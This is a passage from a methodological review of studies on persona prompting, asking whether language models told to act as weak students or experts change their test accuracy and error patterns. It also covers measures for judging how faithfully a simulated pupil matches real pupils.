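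With the instructions, the typical distance from the 50th percentile shrank in every subject and grade, for example from 40.5 to 27.5 points in fourth-grade mathematics. But the percentile rose in 14 of the 66 combinations of model, subject and grade. Some of those rises were toward the 50th percentile, since a few models began below it. Llama-2-70B went from the 24th percentile to the 32nd in eighth-grade mathematics. The longest instruction changed scores the most, but did not always bring them closer to the 50th percentile.

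Percentiles can also hide a real drop at the top of the scale. Llama-3.1-70B, which Srivatsa and colleagues class as stable, fell from the 99.6th to the 97.6th percentile in fourth-grade mathematics. On the underlying ability scale, that is a fall of about two-thirds of a unit, enough to take an average pupil down to the 25th percentile. o3-mini changed by less than a fifth of a unit, so it was stable.

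### Twenty-one models and almost no change

The most negative result came from Li, Chen and colleagues' *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (December 2025). They told 21 models to be weak, average or strong students and gave them 667 questions from the US medical licensing exam, 793 from Cambridge English reading tests, and 1,338 verbal and 1,385 mathematics questions from the SAT, the American college admission test. They deliberately said little about what a weak student is like, to see how the models would understand the term.

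The weak-student role lowered accuracy by less than 0.2 points on average across all 84 combinations of model and exam. The largest drop was 5.5 points, for Llama-2-13B on the medical exam. GPT-5's accuracy went from 94.6% to 93.9% on the medical exam and from 97.6% to 97.8% on the SAT verbal questions.

In the weak role, accuracy was lower than baseline in 47 combinations, higher in 35 and the same in 2, which is not far from what coin tosses would produce. These results give little support to Li and colleagues' statement that the roles generally shifted accuracy in the expected direction.

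Models told to act as students still scored high in two 2026 studies. *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* tested seven baseline methods on three models with SAT algebra questions, and accuracy stayed within 14 points of the ceiling for every type of simulated student. In Balog and Bakken's Norwegian reading study, persona-prompted models scored 96% to 99%, while real pupils averaged 69%.

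In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (October 2026), Xiong, Walker and Jiang had 13 open models answer questions from the medical licensing exam and the equivalent exam for physician assistants. They told each model that it was an examinee but gave no level of ability, and they ran no condition without the role, so the results can't show whether a weak role lowers accuracy. On that question, they rely on the studies by Srivatsa and Li.

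Their own results suggest how an accuracy check could miss an effect. They recorded the probability each model gave to the correct option and whether that option was the most probable. The best probability measure correlated more strongly with how hard real examinees found the questions (0.33 and 0.39 on the two exams) than the best right-or-wrong measure did (0.27 on both). A weak role might, for example, cut the probability of the correct option from 99% to 70%, but the score won't change if the experimenter always takes the most probable option. Li and colleagues report only right and wrong answers, so their results can't rule this out.

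### Why might a model ignore the role?

Researchers most often blame training, because developers train chat models to give correct answers. Milička and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 was too accurate as a toddler because of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model using people's judgments of its replies. They could not test this, because GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in much more than its feedback training and OpenAI had not made a version without that training available. *INSIDE the Student's Mind* (2026) also argues that training models towards correct reasoning conflicts with simulating how pupils reason, which is plausible but not tested by experiment. A proper test would give the same weak role to one model at several stages of its training, and none of these studies did that.

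The nearest thing to a test is *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (2025). It reports that current models are much worse at simulating pupils' errors than at reasoning correctly, and that further training on generated mistakes improves the simulation. This doesn't show that rewarding correct answers caused this weakness. The training data may instead have contained too little work by people who were getting things wrong. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) found that models made to reason aloud as novices were more coherent, wordier and more focused on the solution than real learners. It suggests that this may be because experts write most of the worked solutions in training data.

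The word-problem results count against the simple explanation that more training towards correctness always makes models less willing to fail. If it did, GPT-3.5-turbo should have followed the weak role more readily than its successors, but it lost under 2 points while GPT-4o lost 18. Training also teaches models to follow instructions, including strange ones.

Li and colleagues put more weight on ability itself. They argue that strong models have a "curse of knowledge" and can't ignore the right answer. Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Take Out Your Calculators*, offer some support. They had ten open models play students at four skill levels, and found that the mathematically weaker Gemma models were better at predicting which questions real students find hard than the stronger Llama and Qwen models were. They infer that strong models struggle to produce realistic errors. But Llama-3.1-8B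 and Gemma-3-27B had nearly the same accuracy when answering normally (81% and 83%), while their simulated eighth-graders' results correlated with those of real pupils at 0.44 and 0.72, so something other than ability must explain that gap.

#### Vague descriptions

The word-problem study tested the effect of vagueness more directly. Before using a long persona, it tried single sentences that described a student with above-average or below-average mathematics performance, and the two produced identical outputs. A footnote reports this without figures, but the comparison is informative because the longer prompt then produced large drops in several models' scores. Srivatsa and colleagues likewise found that their longest instruction had the largest effect.

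Besides describing a weak pupil, one of these longer prompts orders the model to make mistakes, and the other tells it to choose a wrong option whenever the average student would fail. Neither study separated the effect of the description from the effect of the instruction to answer wrongly. The distinction matters to anyone who wants an agent that is actually weak, because a capable model can follow an order to err by giving wrong answers on purpose.

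Other researchers have proposed more specific versions of the vagueness explanation. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) points out that the model was not trained to interpret numerical targets such as an ability of −1.5 on the Rasch scale. *MCQ Difficulty Prediction via Modeling Learner Heterogeneity Using Data-Driven Cognitive Profiling* (2026) cites an argument that a valid simulated student needs an explicit statement of what it knows. Both ideas are sensible, but neither paper presents its idea as a tested explanation for why a weak role fails.

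Adding detail may not be enough either. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models personas with 26 attributes and found that the models used only the most stereotypical ones. The tasks concerned personality, moral judgment and self-introductions, so the result may not apply to ability. In the think-aloud study, richer context made the simulated novices even more coherent. o1 still scored 99% when given the full description of the bad pupil, including the order to make mistakes.

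#### Solving the problem first

Many models write out their reasoning before answering. If that reasoning solves the problem, the model has to add the weak role afterwards. In an example from *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026), researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 a pupil's wrong answer, 4, and asked for the reasoning that might have led to it. They told the model to play a confident seventh-grader and commit to a flawed method from the beginning. Instead, it worked out the correct answer, 10, and then added an extra step to force the answer to 4.

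This single example shows that the failure can happen, but not how often. The results for o1 and o3-mini fit the explanation, since OpenAI built both to reason at length before answering and neither got noticeably worse in a weak role. But these two models differ from the others in many ways besides their reasoning.

Li and colleagues provide a better comparison because they ran Qwen3-32B both with and without its reasoning mode. The weak role lowered the model's average accuracy across the four exams by about half a point with reasoning and raised it by 0.8 points without. This is the opposite of what the explanation predicts, although both changes are too small to mean much, and turning off the reasoning mode did not make the model play a weak student.

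What the model reasons about may matter more. GPT-4 played children more faithfully after explaining child development, and the longest grade instruction, which has the model think about the pupil before choosing an answer, had the largest effect. No study here has compared reasoning about the pupil with an equal amount of reasoning about the problem.

#### Refusing the role

Models sometimes decline to play a persona. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024) found that refusal rates differed between personas for almost all the models and datasets tested, and that even personas with similar meanings had different rates. *A Woman is More Culturally Knowledgeable than A Man?* (2024) reported more refusals for personas that people see as less socially desirable. A model might therefore refuse to play someone of low ability because the request looks like an insulting stereotype.

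None of this work tested a low-ability persona. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) comes closest, as it measured refusals across models, tasks and prompt wordings and included a physically disabled person among its personas. But being physically disabled is different from being bad at algebra, so the idea that models refuse low-ability roles remains a conjecture.

Refusal also doesn't obviously explain high scores. Counting refusals as errors would lower accuracy and make the weak role look more successful than it was. Refusal could keep accuracy high only if the model rejected the role and answered as itself, or if the experimenter excluded refusals and scored only the remaining answers.

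It is also hard to tell a refusal from a good performance. The 2024 study of cultural norms searched replies for phrases such as "can't" and "don't". In one reply it lists as a refusal, the persona explains that it doesn't know much about "fancy stuff like traditions", as a real novice might. Milička and colleagues had the same difficulty with "I don't know!" and analysed such replies separately.

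### Can models play down their abilities or not?

Several models appear in more than one of these studies, and their results differ sharply between studies. The table shows scores without the role, then with it. The middle column gives percentiles among real pupils, and the other columns give accuracy.

| Model | Word problems, detailed bad pupil | Grade 8 mathematics, average pupil | SAT mathematics, briefly described weak student |
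|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 76.7% → 75.0% | 70.8 → 11.7 | 72.7% → 75.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.0% → 46.3% | 85.2 → 60.0 | 76.6% → 75.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | not tested | 99.3 → 22.5 | 89.5% → 90.0% |
| GPT-4o | 97.6% → 79.3% | not tested | 90.8% → 90.7% |

A fixed inability to suppress knowledge can't produce this pattern. If GPT-4o were simply too strong to fail, it would not have lost 18 points on problems that it almost always solves. Whether a model complies depends on the combination of model, prompt and task. (The studies may also have used different versions of the same model, which would add to the variation.)

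The tasks differ in how much guidance a model has about how to be wrong. The Maxi chocolate task has one famous wrong answer, and a large literature describes the age at which children stop giving it. A model playing a three-year-old can draw on both. An SAT question has several wrong options, and the model may have read nothing about which one a weak student would pick. This is an inference from comparing the studies, since no one has varied how much is written about the wrong answers while keeping the rest of the task the same.

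The two sides also make different claims. Milička and colleagues mainly found that older simulated children do better than younger ones, while Li and colleagues looked for a gap between a simulated weak student's score and the model's normal one. A model's scores could rise correctly across six simulated ages and still be far too high at most of them, so the right order isn't enough for an experimenter who needs an agent that gets half the questions right.

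Some newer models comply better than older ones. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the weak role on word problems much better than GPT-3.5-turbo did. The strongest evidence of non-compliance is for o1 and o3-mini, whose scores held steady under prompts that greatly changed other models' scores. The scores of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 also held steady, but these models were tested only with Li and colleagues' brief descriptions, which barely affected any model, so it is unknown whether a detailed prompt would work on them. Xiong and colleagues used a 2026 frontier model, Claude Opus 5, but only to rate the difficulty of the questions.

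Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a clear exception to the conclusion of *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* that prompting cannot hold a capable model below its own ability, so that conclusion is too strong as a general rule. Relying on instructions is still risky, because the model's accuracy as the same bad pupil was 93% when the researchers added an example, 74% when they used the description alone and 27% when they asked for a revision.

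## Do models told to be experts score higher?

On factual questions, telling a model that it is an expert usually leaves its accuracy about where it was, and sometimes lowers it slightly. This matters for weak-agent experiments because they often compare a "strong" agent with a "weak" one on the same backbone. If $p_E$, $p_0$ and $p_W$ are the accuracies under an expert prompt, a neutral prompt and a weak prompt, the gap between the two agents has two parts:

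$$p_E - p_W = (p_E - p_0) + (p_0 - p_W)$$

The agent in the worked example scored 92% under the neutral prompt and 65% under the weak role. If it scored 91% as an expert, the gap between the expert and weak roles would be 26 points, even though the expert prompt lowered its score by one point. The experiment would then be comparing an ordinary model with an impaired one, although its write-up might describe a comparison between expertise and inexperience.

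### 162 roles, none better than no role

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, collected 162 roles, 112 of them occupations and the rest relationships such as mother or friend. Their updated study covers nine open models from four families. The models answered 2,410 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, with and without a short sentence in the prompt such as "You are a lawyer".

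No role significantly improved accuracy compared with asking the question without a role. Most roles made no detectable difference, and some lowered accuracy. Roles from the question's field gave slightly higher accuracy than other roles.

Zheng and colleagues found that accuracy rises considerably if someone picks, for each question, whichever role led to the right answer. But picking roles this way would raise accuracy even if the agent were guessing, because 162 independent guesses at a four-option question would almost certainly include at least one right answer. They also tried several ways of predicting the best role in advance, and these often did no better than choosing a role at random.

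### What should an expert persona do?

Most early studies tested only whether a persona changed the score. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) set out what a persona ought to do, then measured how far models complied. They write $M(p,T)$ for a model's accuracy on task $T$ under persona $p$, and $\varnothing$ for no persona.

*Expertise advantage* is the difference that an expert persona makes:

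$$\text{Adv}(p,T) = M(p,T) - M(\varnothing,T)$$

Telling a model that it is an expert should raise its score or leave it unchanged. The score doesn't have to rise, because a good model should do its best without being told it is an expert.

*Robustness* concerns details that have nothing to do with the task, such as "Your name is Gustavo" or "Your favorite color is green". It is the worst result among a set $I_T$ of such personas, and it should be zero:

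$$\text{Rob}(I_T,T) = \min_{p \in I_T} \text{Adv}(p,T)$$

*Fidelity* is whether personas that ought to differ in ability score in the expected order. It is measured by Kendall's $\tau$, which is the number of pairs of personas in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Six levels of education make 15 pairs, so if 12 are in the right order and 3 are reversed, $\tau$ is (12 − 3)/15, or 0.6. Luz de Araujo and colleagues calculated fidelity for education, for specialisation (an expert in history, in ancient history or in Minoan civilization), and for domain match, which is how close the persona's field is to the question's.

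They tested nine open models on 27 tasks with 21,575 questions on facts, reasoning and mathematics. Expert personas did no significant harm on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. These figures count ties as successes, so they are weak evidence of improvement. Llama-3.1-70B improved on 37% of tasks with moderately specialised expert personas. With the most specialised ones, Gemma-2-27B got worse on 22% of tasks and improved on half as many.

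Across all models, fixed labels such as "expert in biology" had no significant effect. Only more specialised labels did, and another model had generated those from each question. A label such as "expert in properties of the ceiling function" also indicates what the question is about, so the gain may come from that hint rather than from the role.

Irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, did more harm. They had a significant effect on 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model, and usually lowered accuracy. The measure itself accounts for some of this, since one of twelve names has to come last even if names don't matter. But luck can't explain the largest drops, which were almost 30 points on tasks with at least 200 questions. An experimenter who calls the strong agent Alexander and the weak one Yumi may therefore be changing their accuracy in ways unrelated to their roles.

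Fidelity was inconsistent. For the largest Llama and Gemma models, accuracy followed the order of the education levels on 51% to 88% of tasks, but the smaller models and all the Qwen models mostly showed no significant order. For specialisation, 74% to 88% of results were not significant. The effects were also small, with each step up raising accuracy by an average of 0.7 points for education, 0.2 for domain match and 0.8 for specialisation. At that rate, the five steps from "uneducated" to a graduate education would add about 3.5 points. Kendall's $\tau$ depends only on the order, so a model can have perfect fidelity to education even if its uneducated persona scores almost as high as its graduate persona.

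Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried three remedies. The first told the model in the prompt that relevant attributes should affect the answer and irrelevant ones should not. The second had the model answer without a persona and then revise the answer in character, and the third combined both. Across all nine models, these remedies weakened the expertise advantage and didn't improve robustness. In the two largest, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, robustness moved closer to zero and expert personas still didn't hurt performance. Fidelity often got worse, especially with revision, probably because the model stayed close to its first answer.

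### Newer results on accuracy

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, report that accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% with no persona to 68.0% with a very short expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. A ceiling effect can't explain this drop, because a model at 71.6% has plenty of room to improve. They suggest, as a possible explanation, that the persona text pushes the model toward following instructions and away from recalling facts.

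Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, report gains of up to 44 points in a study of 20 models and seven tests. Their prompt tells the model that it is an expert, such as a mathematician, and to use that knowledge to think step by step. Here are some of their results on algebra problems with five options (AQuA-RAT), school word problems (GSM8K) and science questions that need common sense (OpenBookQA). Each cell gives accuracy for the plain question, then with "Let's think step by step", then with the expert prompt:

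| Model | AQuA-RAT | GSM8K | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 80.3 / 67.7 / 82.7 | 86.8 / 87.0 / 85.8 | 79.4 / 87.2 / 94.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.3 / 69.3 / 78.7 | 88.5 / 88.0 / 88.8 | 92.6 / 80.2 / 84.8 |
| Phi4-14b | 70.1 / 68.5 / 74.0 | 87.7 / 87.3 / 90.0 | 73.2 / 64.6 / 40.0 |
| Gemma3-12b | 20.9 / 23.2 / 67.3 | 86.2 / 85.2 / 87.4 | 85.4 / 32.8 / 51.4 |

Gemma made the 44-point gain on AQuA-RAT, where its accuracy without the role was close to the 20% expected from guessing. It got over 85% of the word problems right, so it could clearly do some mathematics. The marking procedure may explain the gain. When a reply had no explicit cue such as "The answer is", a fallback rule picked a letter from the text, and a role that changes how a model lays out its reply could change which letter the rule picks. This explanation is a guess, but a gain from chance level is poor evidence that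 the role added expertise.

Two other features of the study favour the expert prompt. The prompt replaces the plain step-by-step instruction with different words, so the comparison doesn't isolate the role. Khan and colleagues also tested all eight candidate roles on GPT-4o-mini and used the best one for the larger OpenAI models, which favours roles that happened to do well on those questions. Even so, Phi4 scored 33 points lower on OpenBookQA with the expert prompt than with the plain question.

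Expert roles in groups of agents have had small effects too. In *Towards Multi-Agent Reasoning Systems for Collaborative Expertise Delegation*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) built teams of three agents on the same 7-billion-parameter model and gave each team expertise in mathematics, finance, medicine or law. Compared with the best team from another field, the matching team scored 1.6 points higher in mathematics, 1.5 higher in health and 1.6 higher in law, but 1.1 lower in business. They report the health and law gains as an average relative improvement of 6.75%, which sounds larger because accuracy was so low (the law team scored 20.8% on law). If they used all 1,101 of the benchmark's law questions, each law score has a standard error of about 1.2 points. They didn't compare any of the teams with one that had no roles, so it's unclear whether assigning expertise improved accuracy at all.

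### Better answers without more knowledge

An expert role can improve an answer when the model already has the information it needs and the role affects how the model uses or presents that information. Hu and colleagues argue that this explains the conflicting findings. On MT-Bench, where a judge model marks open-ended answers out of 10, long expert personas raised scores for extracting information by 0.65 and for science and engineering by 0.60, but lowered them for coding by 0.65 and for humanities by 0.20. In their account, personas help where layout, tone and following the request matter most, and hurt where the model has to retrieve facts or reason precisely. The science persona produced the structured format that the judge preferred, without adding any facts.

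They attribute the improvement in reasoning to formatting and the decline in mathematics to knowledge, which is plausible but a little convenient. Two models trained to imitate the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 gave a more telling result. Every persona improved their reasoning, coding and science scores, whether or not the persona's expertise matched the question. If a writing persona helps with coding as much as a coding persona does, the benefit can't come from coding expertise.

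A role can also raise accuracy by making one answer more likely whatever the case. In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) gave five medical models a one-sentence role, such as emergency physician, and asked whether patients should stay at home, seek routine care or seek emergency care. The role raised accuracy by up to about 20 points for 1,466 emergency department patients with a suspected stroke or mini-stroke, but often lowered it, by about 10 points, for 201 less urgent cases.

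The role also made the models choose emergency care more often, by up to 21 percentage points. That choice will usually be right for a suspected stroke and often wrong for a routine complaint, so this shift could produce both results without any new medical knowledge. An experimenter who tested only the emergency cases would conclude that the role had made the model better at medicine.

Assigning a model an expert role doesn't give it facts it lacks. If the weights contain nothing about a rare enzyme, telling the model "you are a biochemist" doesn't add any information about it.

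### Withholding competence and adding it

This makes the strong–weak contrast uneven, because a prompt can lower a score more easily than it can raise one. An agent can lose a point on a four-option question it knows by choosing any of the three wrong options, but to gain a point on a question it normally misses, it has to come up with the right answer. Sometimes the model has the knowledge but fails to use it, perhaps because it answered too quickly, and then a prompt can help. An expert prompt can therefore raise the score somewhat above the default, but the backbone model limits how much.

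*When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus* (Sarapat, Ruangtanusak and colleagues, 2026) tested three small reasoning models on 1,568 exam questions, assigning them six roles from kindergartener to university teacher. When the prompt only named the role, average accuracy stayed within a point of the no-role score, and the teacher role did no better than the others. A prompt that explicitly banned using knowledge beyond the role's level cut accuracy on questions above that level from 84% to 52% in Gemma and from 90% to 65% in Qwen. The third model, OLMo, barely changed, so telling a model to withhold knowledge doesn't always work either. A model can still follow an instruction to withhold an answer it could give, but telling it to be an expert doesn't supply knowledge it lacks.

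### What can change when accuracy doesn't

When the expert and neutral prompts produce the same accuracy, the label may still have changed almost everything else about the answers. (The scores also have to pass an equivalence test before "the same" is a fair description.)

In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) had three models answer science questions as an expert, a layperson or a randomly chosen person. In a separate prompt, each model estimated how many of ten questions it would get right in that role. The models gave higher estimates as experts than as laypeople, but their actual accuracy stayed about the same. An "expert" and a "novice" running on the same model could therefore be equally good at the task and differ mainly in how confident they sound.

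Expert prompts can also change the content and clarity of explanations. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o mini answered 1,140 open-ended questions, and another model rated the answers out of 5. With a general expert prompt, rated accuracy was 4.05, the same as with no role. Depth of expertise rose from 3.64 to 3.82, but clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.72. These changes were barely visible in the overall score, which averaged these ratings with the others and fell only from 4.39 to 4.37.

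*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found larger shifts in newer models. It compared real requests in which users had assigned a role with copies that omitted the role but kept the same task and constraints. In one pair, the words "as a data scientist" turned a generic plan for predicting sepsis into one that dealt with imbalanced data and included a warning about giving fluids to patients with brain injuries. With the role, a judge model's rating of expert depth rose by 8 to 20 points on a percentage scale for six of the eight models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama-3.3-70B hardly changed on this measure, and Claude's answers became somewhat less complete as procedures.

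When given an expert role, all eight models became 17 to 30 points worse at meeting explicit constraints, such as writing exactly eight sentences. A program checked these constraints, so a biased judge can't explain the drop. The longer answers can't explain it either. In an accuracy check, an expert agent that ignores the requested answer format could lose marks for correct answers. The role also led models to add unsupported statistics and names, although this effect was small and disappeared after the researchers adjusted for length. Ratings of factual correctness mostly rose, but the direction changed when other models did the judging, so the ratings are weak evidence that the roles made answers more accurate.

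## If a weak agent reaches the intended score, is it behaving like a weak agent?

An agent can reach the intended score without behaving like a weak agent, because the score doesn't show which questions the agent missed or which wrong answers it gave. In a study of Norwegian reading tests, Balog and Bakken spoiled a model's answers at random until its average matched the pupils' almost exactly. But the resulting ranking of questions from easy to hard barely resembled the pupils'.

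### Four ways to get 130 right

Suppose that the 200 questions in the worked example consist of 100 easy ones and 100 hard ones. The backbone gets 98 of the easy ones and 86 of the hard ones right, which makes up its 184 under the neutral prompt. The experimenter wants a weak agent that gets 130 right, and four agents manage it:

- An agent with limited knowledge knows most of the easy material and much less of the hard material. It gets 90 easy questions and 40 hard ones right.
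- A script takes the backbone's answers and randomly replaces correct ones with wrong ones. To get from 184 to 130, it keeps each correct answer with probability 130/184, or about 71%. This leaves about 69 easy and 61 hard questions right.
- An agent with a quota of errors adds 54 deliberate mistakes to the backbone's own 16, and makes them all early. If the easy questions come first, it gets 44 easy and 86 hard questions right.
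- Another agent with the same quota leaves its deliberate mistakes until the end. It gets 98 easy and 32 hard questions right.

All four have the same accuracy of 65%, so an accuracy check can't tell them apart. They also score far above chance, so a search for below-chance scores would find nothing. (An agent that sees each question in a separate conversation can't keep count of its errors. It can fill a quota only by erring at random or by judging which questions deserve a mistake.)

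### Where the errors fall

To tell these agents apart, the experimenter needs to know how difficult each question is for the people the weak agent is meant to resemble. *Item-difficulty correlation* is the correlation, across questions, between the share of real respondents who answered correctly and the share of simulated respondents who did. Pearson's correlation measures how close the relationship is to a straight line, and Spearman's uses only the rank order of the questions.

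A correlation ignores the overall level, so simulated pupils who do much too well on every question can still have a high one. *Calibration error* takes the level into account. The experimenter sorts the questions into $M$ bins by difficulty, and compares the real success rate with the simulated one in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i \left| S_i^{\text{real}} - S_i^{\text{sim}} \right|$$

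Here $w_i$ is the share of questions in bin $i$. If real weak participants get 90% of the easy questions and 40% of the hard ones right, the four agents compare as follows. The correlation is between a question being easy and the agent getting it right.

| Agent | Easy right | Hard right | Correlation | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited knowledge | 90 | 40 | 0.52 | 0 points |
| Random spoiling | 69 | 61 | 0.08 | 21 points |
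| Quota filled early | 44 | 86 | −0.44 | 46 points |
| Quota filled late | 98 | 32 | 0.69 | 8 points |

The agent with limited knowledge has a correlation of only 0.52 because it answers each question once, so chance affects many individual results. The agent that fills its quota late has a higher correlation, but only because the hard questions happened to come last. Shuffling the questions would show that its correlation depends on their order.

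The two measures can disagree. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* explains that simulated examinees may distinguish easier from harder questions within a narrow range and still give badly wrong estimates of difficulty. In one example, the typical error was 1.90, although the questions' difficulties ranged only from −2 to 2.

A third measure applies to a whole simulated class. Let $P$ be the distribution of scores among real pupils, $Q$ the distribution among simulated ones, and $M$ the average of the two. The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* is

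$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{M(x)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x Q(x)\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}$$

The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. If half of a real class scores 50% and the other half 90%, while every simulated pupil scores 70%, the averages match but the divergence is 1. An experimenter with one weak agent needs to run it many times to get a meaningful divergence.

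### Which wrong answer?

An agent can also miss the same questions as a weak pupil but choose different wrong answers. The wrong options in a good multiple-choice test correspond to particular mistakes. *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* identifies these mistakes for algebra questions, using a language model to propose them and a person to check them. In one question about a unit rate, option B results from inverting the rate and option C from mistranslating the right-hand side of the equation. A pupil who picks C probably has a specific gap in knowledge, which an agent picking C at random doesn't have. According to *MCQ Difficulty Prediction via Modeling Learner Heterogeneity Using Data-Driven Cognitive Profiling*, some common ways of simulating ability implicitly assume that pupils differ in how often they make errors, not in which kinds they make.

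*Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) scores each wrong answer by dividing the share of students who chose it by the share who chose the most popular wrong answer. If the wrong answers are B, C and D, chosen by 30%, 20% and 15% of students, an agent that answers C scores 20/30, or 0.67. An agent that picked among these three at random would average 0.72, so the averages of 0.73 to 0.78 for several small models in the study are hard to interpret without a random baseline.

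A more informative measure is how often a model's wrong answer was the one students chose most. Across 3,202 four-option questions, this ranged from 49% of errors for one of the smallest models to 59% for larger ones. Choosing randomly among the three wrong options would give about 33%. The models were answering as well as they could, without playing a role, so mistakes that come from a model's own limits somewhat resemble students' mistakes.

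Role-played pupils did less well on a similar measure. In Acquaye and colleagues' study, simulated classes tended to struggle with the same questions as real pupils, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.78 between simulated and real success rates. But the most popular wrong answer was the same for both groups on only 31% to 47% of questions. Acquaye and colleagues give the chance rate as 20% to 25%, which seems too low. With the correct answer excluded, it should be a third for four-option questions and a quarter for five-option ones, so the poorest matches are about what random choice would produce. The two studies used different questions and models, so role-play may not explain the gap in their results.

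Some wrong answers also attract many weak readers but few strong ones. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, tested whether models reproduce this pattern. They gave 42 models Cambridge reading questions and told them to answer as test-takers of low, medium or high proficiency. Only 8 models had accuracies in the right order, and the average gap between high and low was 0.56 points. The overall popularity of wrong options among the models correlated at 0.315 with their popularity among people. The correlation was only 0.086 for how strongly each option separated weaker from stronger test-takers. The prompts were deliberately brief and, like those of Li and colleagues, included no examples of real errors, so more detailed prompts might work better.

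Models also make mistakes that few people would make. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) includes a physics question that 87% of first-year students answered correctly. GPT-5.2 got it wrong in 97% of runs, which the study attributes to a quirk in the English translation. An agent instructed to be weak would probably still make such mistakes, in addition to those its role calls for.

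### The Norwegian pupils and their simulations

Balog and Bakken test most directly whether a matching score implies matching behaviour. Their data came from 80 classes in grades 4 to 6, where 2,359 pupils gave 71,789 answers to 750 questions about 156 texts. Most questions were multiple-choice or true-or-false, but 44 were checkbox questions, which counted as correct only if the pupil judged every box correctly.

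The researchers divided the classes into two halves. They simulated each of the 1,198 pupils in one half, and the simulated pupils answered the same questions as the real ones. They used the other half to measure how closely a second group of real pupils would resemble the first. Six models played the simulated pupils: Llama-3.3-70B, Mixtral-8x22B, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite and Gemini-3.7-Flash.

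The pupils simulated with the plain persona prompt were far too accurate on average, and nearly all of them scored near the top. Random guessing got only 38% right, but its score distribution was closer to the real pupils' (divergence 0.518) than that of any model with the persona prompt (0.634 to 0.773). The researchers also tried writing the whole prompt in Norwegian with two models, which hardly helped.

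Guessing also correlated better with the pupils' item difficulty than any of the persona prompts did, probably because the test mixes question formats. A guesser gets half of the true-or-false questions right but few of the checkbox questions, which the pupils also found hardest. A Pearson correlation of 0.3 or 0.4 on this test is therefore weak evidence that a simulated pupil finds the same passages difficult as real pupils do.

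Balog and Bakken then tried two simple ways to lower the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite. The first was a stronger prompt that described a below-average reader who gets about two out of three questions right, "roughly 65–70% accuracy", and asked for realistic mistakes on the harder questions. The second was random spoiling, in which a script changed each correct answer to a wrong one with a fixed probability, about 29% for Llama, so that the expected accuracy equalled the pupils' average of 68.7%.

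### A simulator with a limited memory

The researchers' own proposal limits the information the model can use when it answers. The model first reads the text and writes down a small number of facts from it. The researchers then remove the text, and the model answers using only those facts. If a question requires three facts and the notes contain only two of them, the model has to answer with incomplete information. This builds weakness into the procedure, although the researchers also instruct the model to act as a fifth-grader in both stages.

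The simulator has two versions. In *single-pass reading*, the model reads the text without seeing the questions and keeps four facts, which it uses to answer every question. In *targeted scanning*, it sees one question first and keeps the two facts that seem most relevant to that question. These limits come from psychological research on working memory and were not adjusted to fit the pupils' scores.

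The table shows how far each method was from the target pupils. The gap is the difference in average accuracy. Both the gap and the calibration error are in percentage points.

| Method | Gap | JSD | Calibration error | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of real pupils | 2.6 | 0.006 | 2.7 | 0.895 | 0.845 |
| Random guessing | 30.9 | 0.518 | 30.6 | 0.409 | 0.319 |
| Llama: plain persona | 27.9 | 0.679 | 28.5 | 0.241 | 0.179 |
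| Llama: 65–70% prompt | 27.7 | 0.661 | 28.4 | 0.220 | 0.210 |
| Llama: random spoiling | 0.1 | 0.102 | 13.0 | 0.216 | 0.065 |
| Llama: single-pass reading | 3.7 | 0.093 | 6.9 | 0.301 | 0.297 |
| Llama: targeted scanning | 23.8 | 0.475 | 24.4 | 0.455 | 0.304 |
| Gemini: plain persona | 28.5 | 0.713 | 29.1 | 0.290 | 0.220 |
| Gemini: 65–70% prompt | 7.3 | 0.106 | 8.2 | 0.340 | 0.320 |
| Gemini: random spoiling | 0.1 | 0.093 | 13.0 | 0.266 | 0.090 |
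| Gemini: single-pass reading | 3.1 | 0.086 | 7.4 | 0.304 | 0.295 |
| Gemini: targeted scanning | 23.8 | 0.470 | 24.3 | 0.454 | 0.298 |

Random spoiling matched the pupils' average to within 0.1 points, closer than the second half of real pupils did. Balog and Bakken write that it failed to reproduce the distribution of scores, but by their figures it did about as well as single-pass reading on that measure. Its failure shows in its calibration error, which was nearly twice that of single-pass reading, and in its Spearman rank correlation, which fell to 0.065 for Llama and 0.090 for Gemini.

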